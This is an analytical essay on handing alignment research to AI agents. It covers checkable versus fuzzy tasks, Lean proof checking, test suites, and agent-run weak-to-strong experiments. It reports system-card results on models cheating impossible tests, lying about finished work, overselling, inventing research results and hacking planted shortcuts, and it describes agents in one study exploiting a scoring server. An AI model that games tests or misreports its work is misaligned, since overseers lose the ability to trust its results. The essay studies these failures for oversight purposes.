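# Checkability and shared error in AI-run alignment research

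## The plan to hand alignment research to AI agents, and what makes work checkable

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people mean them to do, and on finding out whether they do. Some of it is coding, such as writing a program that asks a language model a thousand questions and records how often it lies. Some is experimental, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives as an example the finding by Betley and colleagues that language models become notably misaligned after further training on insecure computer code. Mathematical proofs are rarer. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues tried to define when a developer can defend a model against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, and mathematicians can prove theorems from such a definition. Other alignment research consists of argument,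 such as the 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of how training might produce a model with aims of its own that differ from those its trainers intended.

AI companies now plan to give a growing share of this work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on whether people can tell the agents' good work from their bad work. This is easy for some of these activities. People can check a program by running tests on it, for example, but in 2019 nobody could run a similar test of Hubinger's argument.

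### From a minimal product to generations of agents

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested that researchers did not need to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could instead build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster than they do and try many things at once. It would also ease a shortage of researchers, because a company could buy computing power and use it to do research. By July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever were leading a team at OpenAI that planned to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years, according to the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023).

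Carlsmith later defined the target more precisely and set it higher than the 2022 post had. His target is an AI that safely does all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This target is attractive because anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence directly could also build such an AI, probably sooner.

The plan relies heavily on the 2022 post's premise that judging an idea is often easier than having it. Leike found it easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, and so imagined picking the best of a hundred, or even a million, ideas from a future model. The post answers doubters by arguing that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they will not recognise one from a human colleague either, so automation does not make the problem worse.

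Carlsmith seems right that this line of thought has a gap. People who judge a colleague's work usually also rely on what they know about its source, in particular that the colleague was mostly trying to get things right and not just to please them. When the source is an AI system, they know much less about it and have to rely more on the work itself. Picking the best of a million ideas makes judging harder still, because it selects very strongly for whatever impresses the judge.

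The clearest account of how the plan would run from one generation to the next comes from people who doubt it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, model AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on ways to align Agent N+1. Their evidence then goes into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

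$$P(\text{Agent } N{+}1 \text{ is not scheming} \mid \text{evidence}).$$

Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps study Agent N+2.

The chain must start with an Agent 0 that is not scheming, and its steps must be small enough that each agent can align the next. Bowkis and colleagues add another important condition in a footnote. If Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

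Under the plan, agents at first optimise scores that people have chosen, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the direction and judge what the evidence shows. Later, the agents propose the research directions and the scores, and increasingly write the safety assessments. By then, human researchers oversee the agents much as a funding body oversees its grant holders, by reading their reports.

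### What the companies say they are doing

The companies describe themselves as being in the early stage and progressing. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing almost all of the alignment team's research code and running standard jobs such as evaluations mostly by itself. It was also reading most of the transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike's stated goal is a model that is as good at alignment research as Anthropic's own researchers, and that they would trust more than themselves to do it well.

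OpenAI aims to automate AI research more broadly, including alignment research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system can also do alignment research. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

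OpenAI also found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, though it could calculate these only for tasks whose real outcome it could establish. Those would seldom include judging which experiment matters most. OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Inference code is about as easy to check as research work gets, since it has to run and give the right output, so these failures show that a task can be easy to check but hard to do. The reverse also happens and is more worrying, because an agent can then produce a lot of plausible work without anyone knowing how much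 of it is right.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues sort tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, which they take from a 2024 post by Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a piece of work meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Examples include deciding what a research paper implies and, less obviously, saying what is in a photograph.

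Recognising a bus in a picture is a fuzzy task, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show one. It is still easy to supervise, because almost anybody can say whether a picture contains a bus, and a developer can pay people to make a million of these judgements and train a model on them. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Hiring more reviewers would help if their mistakes were random, since the mistakes would tend to cancel out. But when reviewers all lean the same way, even a hundred of them will agree on the wrong answer, and a model trained on their approval will learn to give it.

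Whole scientific fields have shared errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on little evidence, that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. The experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea. Physics could tolerate the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers are in a worse position, because the decisive test would be to put a possibly dangerous system where it could do serious harm and observe what it does. Alignment researchers therefore have to rely on proxies, measurable things that stand in for the property they care about, as a score on an honesty test stands in for honesty.

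A fuzzy task may still have a right answer. Leike's talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the problem as one where a ground truth (an answer that is right whatever anyone thinks) exists but developers usually cannot get at it. One of Leike's examples is whether a human came to harm at some point in an agent's long series of actions. At present people can mostly tell by reading the record, but Leike expects that to change, which would move the same question from the easy end of the fuzzy tasks to the hard end.

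Crisp tasks also involve more judgment than they appear to. In automated red teaming, for example, an agent attacks a model to bring out bad behaviour. This produces a count of successful attacks, but the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous response and what to put in the write-up. Bowkis and colleagues give a small example of how such a choice can go wrong: an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would not stop the code from running but could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

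### Raising a number, normal science and conceptual research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. They judge the first kind, which he calls "number-go-up", mainly by whether some exact measure has improved. Much of the work that makes AI systems more capable is of this kind, and so is some alignment work, such as lowering the rate at which a model flatters its users.

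The second kind is normal science, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but biologists and physicists have a good record of settling them. Carlsmith attributes this to constant contact with experiment and to formal methods such as mathematics, which he counts as normal science. Most of the alignment experiments he lists are also normal science. They have one advantage over experiments in biology, which is that researchers can open up a model, change it and rerun it at computer speed.

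Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle in time, so people can only think and argue about them. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy and forecasting the far future. Work counts as conceptual because of how it can be checked, not because of the kind of thinking that went into it. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it falls outside this group because it made predictions that physicists could test. The human record is much weaker in conceptual fields than in empirical and formal ones, with disagreements that last for generations.

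The table classifies six alignment research tasks in both ways to show how the two correspond. Carlsmith himself classifies only the flattery score and the insecure-code experiment. The other four classifications are based on the same criteria.

| Task | What can settle it | Crisp or fuzzy | Carlsmith's kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code that runs an honesty test | Running it against tests | Crisp, with judgement calls inside | Closest to raising a number |
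| Prove a theorem about backdoors from an agreed definition | Checking each step | Crisp | Normal science |
| Lower a model's flattery score on a benchmark | The score | Crisp | Raising a number |
| Find out whether training on insecure code makes a model misaligned | Repeating and varying the experiment | Partly fuzzy | Normal science |
| Read a transcript and say whether the agent harmed anyone | A careful reader, for now | Fuzzy, mostly easy to supervise | Normal science (gathering data) |
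| Decide what today's honesty scores imply about a much more capable model | Argument | Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Conceptual research |

The scale ranks tasks rather than topics, so two accounts of the same topic can seem to contradict each other when both are fair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on failures that have public benchmarks. They contrast these with hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight, the search for methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Leike, however, lists scalable oversight among the areas where progress is measurable. The measure is performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between a weak teacher's score and the best attainable score that a training method closes. A researcher can raise that number on problems with known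 answers, but finding out whether the winning method will still work on problems where nobody knows the answer is a separate task that can't be settled with a score.

Researchers disagree, however, about the middle of the table. Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate alignment experiments about as well as they evaluate biology, so he is fairly optimistic about automating them. Bowkis and colleagues stress that somebody must always judge what an experiment on a proxy shows about alignment itself, and they regard that judgement as hard to supervise. Carlsmith partly agrees, describing any safety case (the argument that a system is safe enough to use) as at least partly a conceptual project. It seems best to separate an experiment's result from its interpretation. Other teams can check the insecure-code result by repeating the experiment, but they cannot check in the same way what it means for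 a system that does not exist yet.

Leike is more relaxed. He calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task, and reports that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite working on them for a good part of the year. But he thinks agents can do a great deal in the measurable areas first, and that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. That may well be true, but the rest of the work can still depend on those decisions.

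### Shared errors and honest ones

The agents in this plan are largely copies of one model or of closely related models, so they are likely to share blind spots. This may not matter much where a check is easy to run and independent of the agents. If fifty copies write the same faulty function, the same test fails fifty times. But where the only check is a reader's opinion, a shared mistake can pass every time. Bowkis and colleagues add that training agents for human approval tends to leave just the errors that human reviewers miss. It is therefore plausible that undetected shared errors are concentrated where checking is weakest. However, people might trust their tests so much that the worst errors are in work everyone thought was checked. Undetected errors can't be counted directly, so the evidence has to come from cases where somebody knew the right answer in advance or found it out afterwards.

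An AI system could also produce false research on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside, and Carlsmith postpones it. It makes sense to treat sabotage separately from honest error because the two call for different defences. A code review that catches an employee's innocent bugs may miss bugs the same employee has hidden. Studying how a model behaves on easy problems can help predict its honest mistakes on harder ones, but a scheming model could behave well because someone is studying it. Honest error is in one way more troubling, since it would remain a problem even if developers could prove that none of their agents was scheming.

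The line between honest error and scheming is not always clear. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This behaviour is hard to call honest, but it does not require a lasting hidden objective, so it falls outside the definition of scheming that Bowkis and colleagues use. They count overselling among the errors that reviewers of AI research already have to catch.

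## Code with tests and formal proofs: how cheap checks stop an error

An agent can oversell its work to a reviewer because the reviewer reads the agent's own account of it. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose can also persuade a reviewer when they are wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the mistakes current models make. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing a proof in a formal language. A computer can then check every step, and it doesn't matter how persuasive the proof is.

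### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI agents, write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each inference in a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. It accepts the proof only if every inference follows the rules and the last one yields exactly the statement being proved.

A very small theorem is enough to show this. If two claims p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. In Lean this takes one line:

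```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and everything after it is the proof. The letter h names the assumption that p and q both hold. The kernel infers that h.2, the second half of the assumption, proves q, and that h.1, the first half, proves p. The angle brackets join a proof of q to a proof of p, in that order, which gives a proof of "q and p". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If an agent had written the halves in the wrong order, the kernel would have found a proof of p where it needed a proof of q, and stopped with an error.

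The error would appear no matter how many agents had approved the line. The kernel takes only the statement, the proof and any earlier results the proof uses as input, so the agents' approval can't affect whether it accepts the proof. Even if all the agents accept the same false lemma (a smaller result used to prove a bigger one), the kernel will reject any proof of it. This also makes large teams practical, because an agent can build on another's lemma without trusting the agent that proved it.

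The agents don't have to be careful either. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing formal proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects a hallucinated step and the agent tries again. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small enough for experts to study closely, and programmers have written separate checkers that can recheck the same proof.

Lean users can also add axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean without proving it. The file declares an axiom called "omitted", which makes every proposition true. Van Doorn used it openly to mark missing proofs, but anyone could use the same axiom to prove that 1 = 2. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on, so anyone who runs it can catch this trick in seconds.

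### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel cannot tell whether a statement is the one its author had in mind. Suppose a bank wants a guarantee that its software never lets a customer overdraw an account, and an agent delivers this:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
    balance - withdrawal ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

In words, any balance minus any withdrawal is at least zero. The kernel correctly accepts the proof. But ℕ stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero, so 30 − 100 = 0. The theorem therefore holds even when a customer withdraws £100 from an account holding £30, and it gives the bank no guarantee against overdrafts. If the agent had used integers, where 30 − 100 = −70, the statement would have been false and no agent could have proved it.

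A theorem's assumptions can also be wrong. If they contradict each other, for example by requiring a whole number to be both even and odd, the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion.

Similar trouble comes up in serious mathematics, because a function in Lean normally has to return a value for every input of the right type. Lean defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, for example. In the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of discussions among Lean's users, someone posted a supposed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They then conceded that they had not fully understood how Lean handles restrictions on a function's domain. They rebuilt the proof and reported that the new version had no axioms or gaps and compiled cleanly, but the hypothesis stayed open until November 2026.

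Experts therefore put a lot of care into statements. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on a project that included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

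The zeta function is undefined at s = 1, but Lean's version must have a value there, so the statement excludes that point.

Gomes and Kontorovich, in *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*, state the hypothesis through a related function, eta, and consider only zeros whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1. The word "strictly" matters, because

$$\eta(s)=\left(1-2^{1-s}\right)\zeta(s),$$

and the factor in brackets is zero at infinitely many points with real part exactly 1, such as $s = 1 + 2\pi i/\ln 2$. If the statement had included that edge, it would have been false whether or not Riemann was right. A slip that made the statement too narrow would have been worse, since agents could then have proved it. There are no zeros in the strip with an imaginary part between −14 and 14, for example, so a version restricted to that range would be true simply because it covers no cases.

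One way to gain confidence in a definition is to use it in a proof. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which concerns prime numbers in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and a badly wrong definition would probably have made that proof fail. A misstated lemma in the middle of a long proof tends to be caught the same way, because a later step depends on the correct statement. But no later step depends on the final theorem, so a misstatement there can easily go unnoticed.

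*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a standard set of 488 competition problems written in both English and Lean, and found discrepancies between the two versions in more than half of them. It also tested how often models could read the English problem, state it in Lean and prove that statement, with credit only if the result matched the original problem. The best success rate was about 36%. Other researchers had reported 97% for translation and 69% for proving, which together would suggest about 67%.

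These results are for 2025 models, and today's are much better at mathematics. But competition problems are short and unusually precise, and many claims in alignment research are neither. Researchers had been using this benchmark since 2021, and thousands of correct verdicts from the kernel had not helped correct the statements.

### What a test suite covers

Most research code comes with tests but no proof. A test runs the program on one input for which the programmer already knows the right output. Suppose an agent writes a function that calculates how often a model lies from a list of its answers, each marked as a truth, a lie or a refusal. The function could divide the number of lies by the number of all answers, or by the number of answers that aren't refusals. The table shows what happens if the test suite contains only two cases.

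| Answers | Lies divided by all answers | Lies divided by answers that are not refusals | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lie, 1 truth | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| 2 truths | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| 2 lies, 3 truths, 5 refusals | 20% | 40% | No |

Both functions pass every test, but on the third list one gives twice the lying rate of the other. Adding that list to the suite would distinguish them, but somebody has to think of it first and decide which rate is right. The suite can't cover every possible list, because twenty answers, each with one of three marks, can be arranged in about 3.5 billion ways. A formal proof could cover them all, but its author would still have to decide how to treat refusals.

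An agent that forgets to account for refusals when it writes code will probably forget them again when it writes the tests, and another copy of the same model probably will too. Tests are therefore more useful when they come from a different source. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (a safety report that accompanies the model) includes a benchmark in which people write the tests and the agent never sees them.

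Amazon Web Services uses both proofs and tests to check Cedar, its language for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the company writes a model of the software in Lean, proves security properties of that model, and then tests whether the production code behaves the same way. The proofs can cover every input but apply only to the model, so the production code itself is checked only on the inputs that somebody tried.

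### What agent teams have done with these checks

Until recently, formal proof was slow work done mostly by specialists. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists two landmarks from 2005: Georges Gonthier's proof that four colours are enough for any map, which took about 60,000 lines, and CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof that it translates programs correctly. Checking mathematics by hand was slow too. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Kevin Buzzard's community effort to formalize a proof in Lean began in 2024, with several years of work ahead. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher.

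The same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, with its results fully formulated in Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

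A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would have needed almost 12 working years to get through that proof. Checkers could trust it without reading it if they knew that the kernel accepted it, that it used no improper axioms, and that the final theorem really was the Riemann hypothesis. They could compare the theorem with a formal statement in Mathlib, which mathematicians had written before the proof existed. This is close to the ideal case for handing work to AI agents. The proof was far too long for people to review, but the question was short and more than 150 years old, and experts agreed on what it meant.

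The classification of finite simple groups is a better test of whether checkers can find mistakes that experts share. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat it as a case for studying trust and consensus in mathematics, which seems fair since hardly anyone could check the whole proof. In November 2024, one participant in a Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thread proposed formalizing the proof in Lean as a standard challenge for AI, and thought asking humans to do it was hopeless.

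Less than two years later, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work confirmed the theorem that experts had accepted, but it also exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments. The check found these errors without depending on the experts' consensus.

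Even here, someone has to check the statement. It says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups, and van Doorn's 2019 version defined most of those 26 by lists of generators and equations. If a typing error replaced a real sporadic group with another group, the theorem would be false because the real one would be missing from the list, and the agents would fail to prove it. A definition so loose that every simple group counted as an exception would be more dangerous, because the theorem would then be trivial and the kernel would accept its proof. As the same Zulip participant said, the sporadic groups should be easy to define, but proving anything about the definitions would be much harder.

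Software verification has sped up too. People took 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude had to fix bugs in the code before it could complete the proof.

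The guarantees are narrower than "verified" may suggest. For one library used with RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is much stronger than passing a few thousand tests, since it covers every such input. The proofs do not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program without memory errors can still compute the wrong result.

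Some projects leave more of the judgement to AI. Lean's website describes Tau Ceti, a growing library of formal mathematics. People draw up its roadmaps, AI contributors write and review the code, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. A false proof is very unlikely to get in, but a bad definition might if the AI that reviews it has the same misunderstanding as the AI that wrote it.

### Cheating when a task cannot be done

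Tests are easier to fool than a proof checker. An agent can weaken the tests if it can edit the test files. If it can only read them, it can still write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. To find out how readily models do this, developers give them coding tasks whose tests can't be passed without cheating. For example, the tests might require two different outputs for the same input.

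Anthropic measured how often its models tried to cheat on such tasks, first by default and then when told not to. The figures below come from *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, which reproduces Anthropic's results.

| Model | Cheated by default | Cheated despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% |
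| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per model. If so, the differences in the middle column amount to three attempts at most and may well be chance. The effect of the instruction on Opus 4.7 is too large to dismiss as chance. However, instructions do not reliably prevent cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated 24% of the time by default and 31.6% of the time when told not to.

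Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's models an impossible programming task and counted how often they lied about having completed it. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 lied in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. This 29% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 45%, because lying about a result is different from cheating a test. The two also need different defences, since running the tests will reveal that a program is unfinished but not that it cheated to pass them.

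Newer models do better on related measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks chosen to tempt models into doing so. OpenAI also planted a shortcut in some extremely difficult hacking exercises. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises honestly. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero, on a test with two planted targets, is limited evidence about other work.

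Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that models tried to get hold of answers or hidden tests in roughly 20–28% of episodes on coding tasks during training, depending on the model. Training rewarded the cheating in only about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.12–0.44% for earlier models, which suggests the checks usually worked. But another Claude model, Opus 4.8, decided what counted as rewarded cheating, so the reward figures leave out any that it missed.

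The checks worked much less well where models were learning to operate a computer through its screen. Some tasks began at a login page for which the model had no password, and training rewarded models that guessed one. Anthropic audited all of these environments and found that about half either encouraged cheating or made it easy. It had tested the environments before using them, but with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the loopholes. This is a weakness of using tests to check a series of increasingly capable agents, because a later model may easily cheat the same test suite that an earlier one could not.

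Once cheating is common, even a simple score needs interpretation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The answer was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports. Every task had a definite criterion of success, and the result still varied by a factor of about 25. (The same problem affects scores in alignment research itself.)

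In ordinary use such behaviour is much rarer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. One of OpenAI's examples was making up research results. At that rate, a research programme that ran 100,000 such tasks would have about 250 incidents to find. A test suite would catch an invented result only if one of its tests recomputed it.

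### Choosing what to check

Some mistakes happen after all the checks have run. Anthropic's (2025) system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, gave wrong figures for the company's own impossible-tasks evaluation. Anthropic published the correct figures that August, in a document about a later model, and corrected the original in September. The published figures were wrong for months even though counting how often a model cheats is about as clear-cut as research gets.

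A bigger difficulty is deciding what the theorem or the tests should be. Kleppmann expects that as AI automates the proofs, the hard part of verification will become writing the specification, the exact description of what a program should do. Kleppmann also thinks writing a specification is much easier than writing the proofs by hand. That is probably right for a compiler or a login system, because engineers broadly agree on what those should do and users complain when they don't do it.

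A measure of honesty is harder to specify. Agents could prove that the function in the earlier example correctly divides the number of lies by the number of all answers for every possible list of answers, but they could not prove that this is the right way to measure lying. A refusal may be an honest way to avoid a question, or the model may refuse exactly when it would otherwise have lied. Whether to count refusals as honest depends on what the researchers want to know, and reasonable researchers could disagree. If every agent on the team happens to count them as honest, no test or proof fails, and the safety report gives a lying rate of 20% for a model that refused five questions and lied on two of the five it answered.

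## Alignment research with a score: what agent teams achieved and how the score misled

Alignment researchers often measure a model's behavior with a score, such as how often it lies. They train a model in some new way, run a benchmark, and treat a better score as a sign that the model behaves better. Agents can now do all of this themselves, and in 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which teams of agents spent days raising such scores. The agents did much better than the human researchers in both comparisons, but it was harder to tell how much of the improvement was real.

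### A weak model teaching a stronger one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can't test this yet, so they use a weak model in place of the human supervisor and have it train a stronger one. The weak model labels the training data and gets many of the labels wrong. A strong model that copied the weak one exactly would repeat these mistakes, so the aim is to find a training method that makes it perform better than the weak model.

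In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model was about eight times the size of the weak one, and its main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could measure success by performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{score reached}-\text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{best attainable score}-\text{weak teacher's score}}$$

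The best attainable score is what the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the best attainable score is 80%. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model only matched its teacher, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment without the correct labels. The agent came up with a method, wrote the code, trained the strong model and sent the model's answers to a server, which returned a PGR. The agents also posted findings on a shared forum and could download each other's code. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets.

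Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at about $22 each, or roughly $18,000 in total. The result is impressive, but the comparison somewhat favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the two authors were tuning known ones.

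One method the agents came up with, Overlap Density, scored 0.75. The strong model represents every training example as a long list of numbers, and similar examples get similar lists. The method checks, among other things, whether the teacher gave an example the same label as it gave to similar examples. It then trains the strong model on the half of the data that does best on these checks. The idea makes sense because an isolated wrong label will usually disagree with the labels of similar examples, though Wen and colleagues call it alien.

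However, if the teacher is wrong about a whole class of similar examples, the labels around each mistake are wrong too, and the mistake passes the check. This is a serious weakness in a method meant for human supervisors, because systematic mistakes are what make a task hard to supervise.

### Moving the methods to other tasks

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on two new tasks, checking answers to mathematics problems and checking computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much weaker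 for code.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial gives little evidence of how the 0.97 method would have done. The method corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's preference between two replies, and on the production data this preference was too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured it too crudely. More generally, they find that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

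### Gaming and luck

Some of the agents' gains did not come from learning from a weak teacher. Agents found patterns in the data that revealed correct answers, extracted information about the answers from the scoring server, and on the coding task got answers without using either model. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed no more than about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

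Luck inflated the scores as well. Every score contains some random error, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the best is partly selecting for lucky errors. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will then be about 5 points too high on average, even without cheating.

Researchers usually avoid inflated scores by choosing a method on one set of examples, the validation set, and then measuring it once on another, the test set. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set was really a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Even an honest agent would have produced an inflated score under these rules.

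### Ten failures and a stricter score

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues had tighter rules. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time, by training small models (2 to 7 billion parameters) to behave better. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

The agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked that the code matched the paper and obeyed the rules. The agent couldn't change the paper afterwards, which stopped it from inventing a justification once it knew the result.

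Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap that a method closed:

$$c=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{original score}}$$

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks means multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on the third, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't do well by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

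They also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's results on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Both this check and the geometric mean matter a good deal for the comparison with people.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

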